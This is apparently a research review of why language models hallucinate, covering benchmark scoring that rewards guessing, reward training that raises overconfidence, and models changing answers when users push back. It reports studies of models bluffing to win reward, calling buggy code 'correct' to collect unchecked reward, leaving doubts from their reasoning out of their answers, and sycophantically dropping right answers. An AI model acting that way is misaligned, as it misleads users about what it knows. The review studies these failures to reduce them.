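The study supports the mechanism, but it can't show how much of a current chatbot's hallucination comes from rare facts. It measured hallucination in freely generated biographies, whereas chatbots mostly answer questions. Its two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem it tested.

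Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that abandoning calibration is not enough alone to stop a model from hallucinating altogether. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements absent from its training text. Since they assume the text is entirely true, any falsehood must be a new statement, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. They also prove that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, because true statements are rare among the unseen ones and the model can't distinguish them from the false ones. More training text doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

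The proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic. A model that has learned to add can write "17 + 38 = 55" without having seen it, so a model is much less likely to be wrong about unseen statements when they follow rules it can learn.

The rare-fact account does not explain invented references well. Researchers publicise their papers, so a title may appear on a personal web page, in a curriculum vitae and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented references have been one of the most prominent kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reply that the singleton rate sets only a minimum for the error rate, and that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) suggested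 that changes to pretraining might prevent invented references, but not errors about facts that really are rare.

This reply is consistent with the general theorem, but it explains errors only after they occur. A "poor model" is harder to identify in advance than the singleton rate, which can be counted from the training text. Miao and Kearns chose to work with rare facts partly because researchers can't manipulate the misclassification rate as easily.

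Models also err about things they apparently know. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. In their example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" must be Enrico Fermi rather than Albert Einstein, but a model may still pick Einstein because it strongly associates him with relativity. Across 2,925 questions and eight setups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when models gave only a name. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

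Models failed in the same way on everyday choices. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. On 500 questions with similar traps, Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to how often associations appear in pretraining. Their mathematical argument is weaker evidence than their experiments because it assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the right answer and the tempting one, which is close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. Kalai and colleagues' preprint lists poor models and unusual prompts as causes of error, and these errors could be classified under either. But better abstention may not help much, because a model that favours Einstein due to a strong association may show no sign of uncertainty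 that would lead it to abstain.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some theorists go further and argue that every possible language model must hallucinate. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the argument, which uses the diagonal method from the theory of computation. Roughly, one numbers all possible models and writes an answer key that differs from model 1's answer to question 1, from model 2's answer to question 2, and so on. By that key, every model gets at least one answer wrong, whatever its design or training.

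The argument gives no indication of how often a model will err on questions people actually ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the proof but argues that the errors can be made too rare to matter.

Kalai and colleagues argue more directly that hallucination is not inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that answers from a calculator and a fixed database, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Under the diagonal argument, that reply counts as a failure to match the answer key, so the disagreement is partly about what a hallucination is. This report defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood presented as fact, and by that definition Kalai and colleagues are right.

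Their own theorem implies, however, that such a program can't closely imitate ordinary text, so its δ must be large. They therefore regard errors as unavoidable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. A model that has learned to abstain can still report its confidence accurately. OpenAI adds that recognising a limit can be easier than overcoming it, since a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

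### Why abstaining never wins under right-or-wrong marking

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain on everything it would otherwise get wrong, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. In their proof, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. The list of plausible answers is finite and includes at least one right answer, so the model should give at least one of them a chance p > 0 of being right. Giving that answer has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0.

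If the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.1. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses will score about 100 points and give about 900 wrong answers, while a model that abstains will score zero. The benchmark score doesn't reflect the wrong answers. If it deducted a point for each one, the guessing model would score about −800, which is why Kalai and colleagues favour error penalties.

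Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds no answer. Greater knowledge can't remove it entirely either, since some questions have no available answer.

The scoring also rewards invented precision. If a test asks for a date, "September 30" might earn the point but "sometime in autumn" can't, even when autumn is all the evidence supports. However, the proof doesn't explain why models leave out hedges, because a grader who checks only the date would give "Probably September 30" the same mark as "September 30". So right-or-wrong scoring can explain why a model answers at all, but not the unhedged wording that Sadi and colleagues found in most wrong answers. The human raters and reward models used in post-training are more likely causes of that wording.

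Kalai and colleagues also showed that a model's accuracy score can understate how many questions it could answer correctly if it abstains often. When they reran SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini, which abstains far more often than o4-mini, answered 16.0% of the questions correctly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test was therefore due to its abstentions.

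### What the influential benchmarks reward

To find out how common this kind of scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations featured on four prominent leaderboards in June 2025.

| Evaluation | What it tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects, multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following precise writing instructions | None |
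| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| WildBench | Replies to real users' requests | Partial |
| BBH | 23 difficult reasoning tasks | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing faults in software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | None |

WildBench, the one exception, may still favour bluffing. It scores replies out of ten, giving 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than a reply with invented facts. Humanity's Last Exam reports how well models' confidence matches their results, but its headline figure is accuracy.

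The count is a convincing description of the scoring, but it probably overstates the effect on factual answers because it includes benchmarks such as IFEval, which might ask for a summary of more than 300 words without commas. "I don't know" would be an odd response to that. The count also depends on the choice of leaderboards. The organisation behind HELM, one of those leaderboards, also runs a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but that test isn't part of the flagship ranking Kalai and colleagues reviewed.

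People can also overlook the difference between errors and abstentions even when a benchmark records it. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* described an ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible with the fewest wrong answers, and the test counts questions "not attempted" separately. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy was often still the main result reported.

At least one major ranking has changed since the review. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers, as a component of version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, an overall score for comparing models. In version 5.0, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total score and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate defined earlier) makes up 5%.

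Although accuracy has twice the weight, this combination can discourage guessing. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on the other 25. Its hallucination rate is 25/50, so it earns 5 of the 10 points for accuracy and 2.5 of the 5 for avoiding hallucination, a total of 7.5. If it then guesses on ten of the questions it had skipped and gets five right, its accuracy points rise to 5.5. But 30 of the 45 questions it didn't get right are now wrong answers, so its points for avoiding hallucination fall to about 1.7. The total drops to about 7.2, even though half the guesses were right. These two measures make up only 15% of the index, however, and a developer can advertise the accuracy figure alone.

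### Whether the scores shape the models

Many tests reward guessing, but this helps explain why chatbots guess only if developers let those tests influence what they build. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, when choosing data, designs and algorithms. Their evidence is mostly that the companies publicise the scores. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results for many of the same tests.

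This makes the claim plausible but doesn't show that a developer ever rejected a more cautious model because of its lower accuracy. However, Kalai and colleagues found that a simple consistency check reduced both errors and accuracy in four leading models. The check made a model abstain when two of its own answers disagreed. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had a reason to reject the check. OpenAI writes in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess.

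The clearest causal evidence comes from experiments that use the score as the training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two ways of scoring them. When wrong answers and abstentions both scored −1, training did not favour abstentions over errors, and abstention quickly fell to nearly zero. When abstentions scored 0 and errors −1, the model continued to abstain on a meaningful share of questions. *KARL* (2026) likewise found that right-or-wrong rewards raised accuracy but eliminated abstention.

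Rewarding admissions of uncertainty can make a model guess less. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, full credit for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. The model had rarely abstained before, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. These figures imply that its correct answers fell from roughly 22% of all the questions to about 18%, while its wrong answers fell from more than 75% to about 27%. Most users would probably prefer the model after this change, but it would rank lower on an accuracy leaderboard.

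Penalising errors can also make a model abstain too often. In *KARL*, a fixed scale of 1 for right, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong could lead a model to abstain on everything. When every attempt at a question is either wrong or an abstention, the abstentions score higher, so training makes abstaining more likely. Once every attempt is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) calls its own analysis of such failures a "dynamical caveat" to the case for error penalties. Although the scoring rule determines whether guessing or abstaining is optimal, training may not settle at the best balance between them.

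These experiments show that using right-or-wrong scores as rewards can eliminate abstention. A public leaderboard influences models less directly, because developers decide how to respond to its results, and their responses vary. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that, on AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus had one of the lowest rates. Their developers all faced the same leaderboards, so something else must explain the differences, such as company priorities or training methods.

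OpenAI also released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though its SimpleQA accuracy was slightly below that of the older o4-mini (22% against 24%). An incentive to pursue accuracy should discourage that choice. The later GPT-5.5 fits the argument better because, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, it knew more than its competitors but admitted ignorance less often. That is what one would expect if developers pursued accuracy, although one model can't show why its developer made it that way.

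Tests that penalise errors don't necessarily rank the most cautious model first. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led an early AA-Omniscience ranking with a net score of 13, despite its 88% hallucination rate, because it got 54% of the questions right. Artificial Analysis then added AA-Omniscience to its main index, the sort of change Kalai and colleagues recommend. Two versions of Gemini 3 Pro's successor, Gemini 4, now have hallucination rates of 4% on the revised test. The timing fits Kalai and colleagues' theory, but Google may have had other reasons to make the model more cautious, and the questions had also changed.

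## How training on preferences and rewards raises expressed confidence

Right-or-wrong scoring can explain why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it leaves out words like "probably". Post-training could add this unwarranted confidence in several ways. The model may imitate example answers whose writers never admit ignorance. Human raters may prefer confident text, and reward models, which are trained on raters' choices to score new answers in their place, may give it higher scores. Reinforcement learning may reward the model only for a correct final answer.

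Researchers have causal evidence for two of these pathways. Changing which answers a reward model scores highly changes the confidence expressed in a language model's output, and rewarding only correct answers eliminates "I don't know" responses. The evidence on imitation is weaker, because most of it compares models before and after a training stage that changed many things at once.

### How much calibration suffers overall

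*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the combined effect of post-training on six open-weight models, a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. It compared each base model, run with a plain prompt, with its post-trained version, run once with the same plain prompt and once in the chat format, which marks each message as the user's or the assistant's. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and confidence was the probability the model gave each of the four options.

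To calculate the calibration error, they sorted these probabilities into ten bands and measured the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of options that were right. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more options. If options given a probability of about 90% were right only 70% of the time, that band's gap would be about 20 points.

| Average of six models | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
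|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| Calibration error | 6.2 points | 19.3 points | 22.0 points |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Post-training made the models slightly more accurate but much less well calibrated. The chat format contributed only 2.7 of the 15.8 points of extra calibration error. The increase varied a lot between models, with the error rising from 5.7 to 10.9 points in the larger Llama model and from 6.2 to 42.1 points in the smaller Gemma model. Post-trained models have usually been through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't show which kind is responsible.

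### The same answer as the model's own or the user's

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each post-trained model a question with an answer already filled in, repeating this for each of the four options. The answer appeared sometimes in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and sometimes in the user's message. They then measured how likely the model rated the answer to be correct in three ways: the probability it gave to the word "true", a percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

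| Measure | Extra confidence in "own" answer, six open models | Extra confidence in "own" answer, GPT-5.2 | Calibration error, "own" answer | Calibration error, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points | 28.8 points | 19.0 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points | 60.8 points | 42.9 points |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 points | 22.2 points | 50.1 points | 24.0 points |

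(The calibration errors are for the six open models.)

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, when the user supplied the answers, and between 198% and 315% when the model appeared to have supplied them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it had reason to give. If the model mainly deferred to the user, its confidence would have been higher in the user's answers.

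But the researchers wrote every option into the assistant's turn, so three of every four "own" answers were options the model would not have picked. The two verbal versions of the prompt also asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

The study recommends showing the model its answer as if the user had written it, then asking for its confidence. On the verbal scale, this remedy brought the average error below even the base models' 34.0 points. But three-quarters of the answers in this test were wrong, so any prompt that lowered confidence in every answer would have scored better. The remedy looks more convincing on questions without listed options, including school maths and common misconceptions, where it reduced calibration error by an average of 6 to 18 points. The experiment did not include base models, so it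 doesn't show that post-training causes the ownership bias.

### Imitating example answers

Imitation trains a model to predict the next token in example answers, which is the same objective as in pretraining. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that this objective tends to produce calibrated models. They put each question to a model 50 times, grouped the replies by meaning, and took the share of the most common meaning as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies meant "Paris", the confidence was 70%. In base models that answered without reasoning first, this figure closely matched the share of right answers on both trivia and maths. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

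Like Kalai and colleagues, they reason that training should remove any miscalibration that is easy to correct. Miscalibration about the meanings of whole answers is easy to correct only if the model can tell, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed. The argument applies to training by imitation but not to training on preferences, which has a different objective.

A 2023 family of models built on Mistral 7B fits this prediction. The base model and a version fine-tuned only to imitate examples were both better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences. This is only one family, and an old one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues have since found miscalibration in post-trained models from 2025, but they did not separate the effects of the training stages.

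Imitation could still teach a model to sound overconfident. If every example answer has the form "The capital is X", a model that copies them will use that form whether its best guess has a 95% or a 40% chance of being right, even though the probabilities it assigns to possible answers can stay accurate.

In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tracked abstention through the training of Tülu 3, a 2024 model whose developers released a copy after each stage. Training it to imitate example answers made it abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question, but much less on questions that lacked a necessary detail, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. They suggest the example answers included few such questions, though they did not retrain the model with more of them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning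 When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that first training on examples of abstention can help a model recognise when to abstain, so the choice of examples matters. Neither result shows that a shortage of such examples is why chatbots state their guesses so plainly.

### Raters and reward models that prefer confident text

The direct tests of this pathway date from 2024. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often hedges and emphatic phrases appeared in the datasets used to train an open reward model, which pair a preferred text with a rejected one. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The raters therefore showed no preference for emphasis and only a mild preference against hedging. Even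 the result for hedging is a correlation, since the hedged texts may have been rejected because they were worse in other ways.

The reward model's preference was much stronger. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with replies that differed in how certain they sounded. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A model trained on such scores would learn to state its answers plainly, without hedges or emphasis. Most of the wrong answers in Sadi and colleagues' 2026 test read this way, but the developers of the tested models may have used quite different reward models.

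*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence by adding a high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a low score to another. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even when raters had originally rejected the answer.

They then tested whether models trained with this preference pick it up. They trained a model on the same prompts with either an ordinary reward model or one they had adjusted to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. With the adjusted version, the calibration error of Llama 3 8B fell from 22.2 to 12.1 points on a common-sense test and from 54.8 to 39.9 points on TruthfulQA. Since only the reward model differed, this is causal evidence that its preferences affect the confidence the trained model reports.

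Ordinary preference training does not always worsen calibration. Leng and colleagues write that it did in their experiments, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons with the model trained only to imitate examples. Accuracy also often rose, in one case from 55% to 74% on school maths problems, and a model that gets more answers right can become more confident without becoming more overconfident.

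Newer evidence on preferences is less direct and mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues reported that Tülu 3's preference-training stage tended to increase abstention. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, AI reviewers gave scientific paragraphs lower scores after qualifications were removed from the text. A reward based on such reviews could push a model to hedge too much. The effect of preference training seems to depend on what the judge prefers.

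### Paying only for a correct final answer

Developers often train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, "I don't know" gets no credit, as on most benchmarks.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models this way on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models abstained on 1% or fewer after training.

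They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. In three of the models, abstention on the same word problems rose to between 79% and 85%. The fourth and smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reached only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems to learn to abstain. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by no more than five points, but fell by seven to ten points in three models on a set of 40 competition questions.

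These runs give causal evidence for the pathway, and they agree with the results from *TruthRL* and *KARL*. It's less clear how well the remedy teaches a model to recognise its limits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on a set of unanswerable factual questions rose from 9% to 99%, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned to reason about what it knows. But all their answerable questions were mathematical, so the model might also have begun refusing factual questions it could answer.

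Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out when a reward will favour one kind of reply over another. Suppose a correct answer pays r, the model's answers are correct with probability p, and "I don't know" always pays b. Answers then earn p × r on average, so to a first approximation training favours answering when:

p × r > b

Right-or-wrong marking gives no reward for abstaining (b = 0). If b is too high, the model earns more by abstaining, even on problems it could solve. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model in the abstention test, answered about 70% of its training problems correctly. With a reward of r = 1 for a correct answer, answering and abstaining therefore earn about the same on average when b is near 0.70.

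The same comparison can predict false assurance when a program can check only one of two verdicts. Bottman and Oblomkov asked small models whether a piece of code was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input that made the code fail, which a program could confirm, or answer "correct", which earned a reward without any check. One model's inputs made the code fail 73.5% of the time. If both verdicts earned the same reward, calling a buggy program "correct" would earn more on average than trying to expose the bug.

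Across the tasks, no run ended in wholesale bluffing when honest attempts earned more reward on average than the unchecked verdict. Some runs in which honest attempts earned slightly less also avoided this, because the model's attempts improved fast enough during training. Rewarding honest attempts too heavily caused the opposite error. When attempts to expose a bug earned three times as much on average, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In a separate task on logical deduction, a simple detector could still recover the correct verdict from a model's activations after its answers had collapsed into bluffing.

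### Whether reasoning models abstain less

AbstentionBench tests the effect of reasoning training more broadly. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or have an answer that may have changed since training. Others depend on personal opinion, lack a necessary detail or leave the user's intention unclear. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains, and replies with caveats or partial answers can count as abstentions. A language model marks the replies, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

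Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even in maths and science, where reasoning had made one of the models, s1.1, more accurate. When a question lacked information, the models often invented it and carried on. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate still, but its abstention stayed level on one set of maths problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 showed no consistent pattern across levels of reasoning effort.

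This drop is limited evidence about the effect of rewards, because both models learned to reason by imitating solutions from stronger reasoning models, not through their own reinforcement learning. In a more direct comparison, Tülu 3 abstained less after its last stage of training, which rewarded verifiably correct answers.

The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have some internal sign that a problem is unsolvable but don't state this in their answers. But reasoning doesn't always produce overconfidence. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead over the others, so the models were underconfident.

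The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results show that reasoning models can learn to abstain more. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, an earlier reasoning model. The cause of the difference isn't public. As *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out, developers have not documented the reward functions of leading reasoning models, so the causal evidence comes from small open models.

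### Calibrated probabilities and an overconfident manner

In *The Polite Liar* (2025), DeVilling argues that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still mislead its readers. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", users who trust the replies will be wrong 30% of the time and won't be able to tell when.

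DeVilling attributes overclaiming to training on human preferences, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and bullshitters, who are indifferent to it. DeVilling argues that if raters reward answers for seeming reliable, training will produce the same indifference in a system that has no intentions. DeVilling proposes rewarding models for matching the strength of their wording to their evidence. The paper expresses this as a ratio of confidence to evidential support, where a value well above 1 means an overclaim, but concedes that nobody yet has a good way to measure the support.

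The essay is conceptual and has no data of its own, but other researchers' measurements support its central distinction. When Nakkiran and colleagues prompted base models to reply in a full sentence, the models were well calibrated over repeated samples, but a user who saw only one reply would not have seen how much the answers varied. How users read plain statements also matters. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI's replies to hard trivia questions and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and on hedged openings only about 10% of the time.

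The description fits base models better than the chatbots DeVilling has in mind, because post-training often makes both a model's probabilities and its wording less reliable. GPT-5 was a partial exception in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' medical test, where its stated confidence stayed close to its accuracy until the researchers replaced the correct option.

DeVilling's explanation is less well supported than the distinction. DeVilling writes that raters "consistently prefer" assertive answers, but Zhou and colleagues found a gap of about half a percentage point in how often hedges appear in the rating data they examined. The claim that truth has no influence on the reward is also too strong, because preference training made Llama 3 8B more accurate on most of Leng and colleagues' tests. And the models that Shi and colleagues trained almost entirely stopped saying "I don't know" under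 a reward that depended only on whether the answer was true.

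## What happens when a user challenges the first answer

When a user asks "Are you sure?", a chatbot that has just stated something as fact will often apologise and add caveats. These caveats alone don't show that the challenge has made the model better calibrated.

A challenge is useful only if it makes the model withdraw or soften a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. If six of ten answers are right, and the model withdraws three of the four wrong ones and one of the right ones, five of the remaining six are right. Better calibration alone would not help much, since a model that gives every answer the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated.

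Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. One form is capitulation, where the model gives up an answer under pressure without a good reason to think it wrong. Users can easily mistake this for humility, especially when they don't know that the first answer was right.

### Clinging to an answer and overreacting to disagreement

Models can seem stubborn in one conversation and easily swayed in the next. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied both tendencies in a single experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, 2,000 two-option questions, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3, and used its output probabilities to measure its confidence in each option.

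In a second turn, the researchers gave Gemma advice attributed to another language model and asked for a final answer. The advice supported the first answer, opposed it, or was blanked out. The prompt also stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% (no better than chance) to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could pair any advice with any accuracy.

They also varied whether Gemma saw its own first answer or "xx" in its place. Comparing the two conditions shows the effect of seeing the answer, because a model has no memory of an answer that is missing from its prompt. This comparison would not be possible with people, who can't be made to forget an answer they have just given.

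Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed the first answer, these figures rose to 85.0% for hidden answers and 39.2% for visible ones. Gemma never changed a visible answer when the advice was supportive or blank.

Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, the tendency to stick with an answer because it is one's own. They ruled out simple copying with an easy task in which Gemma chose which of two numbers was even. When they replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed the visible answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer that appears in their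 own turn.

The experiment also showed an overreaction to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in confidence with the change required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. When the first answer was hidden, supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence 1.095 times as far as the rule required, and opposing advice moved it 2.58 times as far.

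Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. If Gemma's answer is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If Gemma's answer is wrong, the adviser is right, which happens 70% of the time. Bayes' rule gives:

new confidence = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

Gemma should lose about 17 points of confidence and keep its answer. A shift 2.58 times as large lowers its confidence by about 43 points, to 37%, so it changes its answer. The 2.58 is an average over many questions and stated accuracies, so individual shifts will differ.

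Gemma's switching points show the same overreaction. An ideal reasoner would switch only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched half the time at 77% confidence when the adviser was 50% accurate, at 92% when the adviser was 60% accurate, and at 96% when the adviser was 70% accurate. On two-option questions, an adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than chance and should have had no influence.

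Kumaran and colleagues also scored how far each model's final confidence in its first answer was from the ideal. Positive scores mean overconfidence and negative scores mean underconfidence, so a score of 0.210 means the model's confidence was roughly 21 percentage points too high.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
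| None | visible | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Supporting | hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Supporting | visible | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Opposing | hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposing | visible | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

When the first answer is visible, as in ordinary chats, Gemma 3 12B's score improves from 0.210 without advice to 0.086 with opposing advice (lower is better). This is probably because two errors partly cancel, not because Gemma's judgment improves. Disagreement makes the model too doubtful, which offsets some of the overconfidence caused by seeing its own answer.

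The worked example shows how this can happen. Kumaran and colleagues found that when the answer was visible, opposing advice moved confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have, after allowing for the boost from seeing the answer. That would take Gemma from 80% to about 46%. Adding back a boost of about 21 points gives 67%, which is close to the correct 63%, although neither the overreaction to advice nor the boost was sound.

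Opposition makes Gemma 3 27B better calibrated because the model's overconfidence and its overreaction to opposition almost cancel out. This improvement does not carry over to GPT-4o, which suggests that opposition does not improve judgment itself. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reacted more strongly to opposition, so its score went from 0.136 (too confident) to −0.250 (far too doubtful). The later GPT-5.2 also gives up right answers too readily.

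### What "Are you sure?" does to right and wrong answers

Kumaran and colleagues' scores compare models with an ideal reasoner, so they do not directly measure whether a challenge affects wrong answers more than right ones. Measuring that requires tracking right and wrong answers separately after a challenge.

Early work focused on the harm a challenge can do. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) recounts the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, in which Laban and colleagues found that asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks. Later models differ too much from each other for an average to describe any of them well. Also in 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported that five leading assistants wrongly admitted to mistakes when users pushed back. They traced this partly to human raters and reward models that sometimes scored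 an agreeable wrong answer above a right one. Some more recent models still wrongly admit to mistakes when challenged.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models from 2025 the same 200 maths and reasoning questions. They replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. Each percentage below is a share of either the initially right answers or the initially wrong ones.

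| Model (right at first) | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (169) | 2 (1%) | 7 (23%) | 14 (8%) | 11 (35%) |
| GPT-5.2 (133) | 72 (54%) | 6 (9%) | 30 (23%) | 11 (16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (131) | 9 (7%) | 10 (14%) | 93 (71%) | 11 (16%) |
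| Llama 4 Scout (73) | 6 (8%) | 12 (9%) | 14 (19%) | 18 (14%) |

Under both challenges, Gemini 3 Pro corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than it gave up of its right ones, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled mild doubt fairly well but gave up 71% of its right answers when told it was wrong. These counts exclude cases where a model replaced a wrong answer with a different wrong answer or withdrew it, so they understate how often models abandoned wrong answers.

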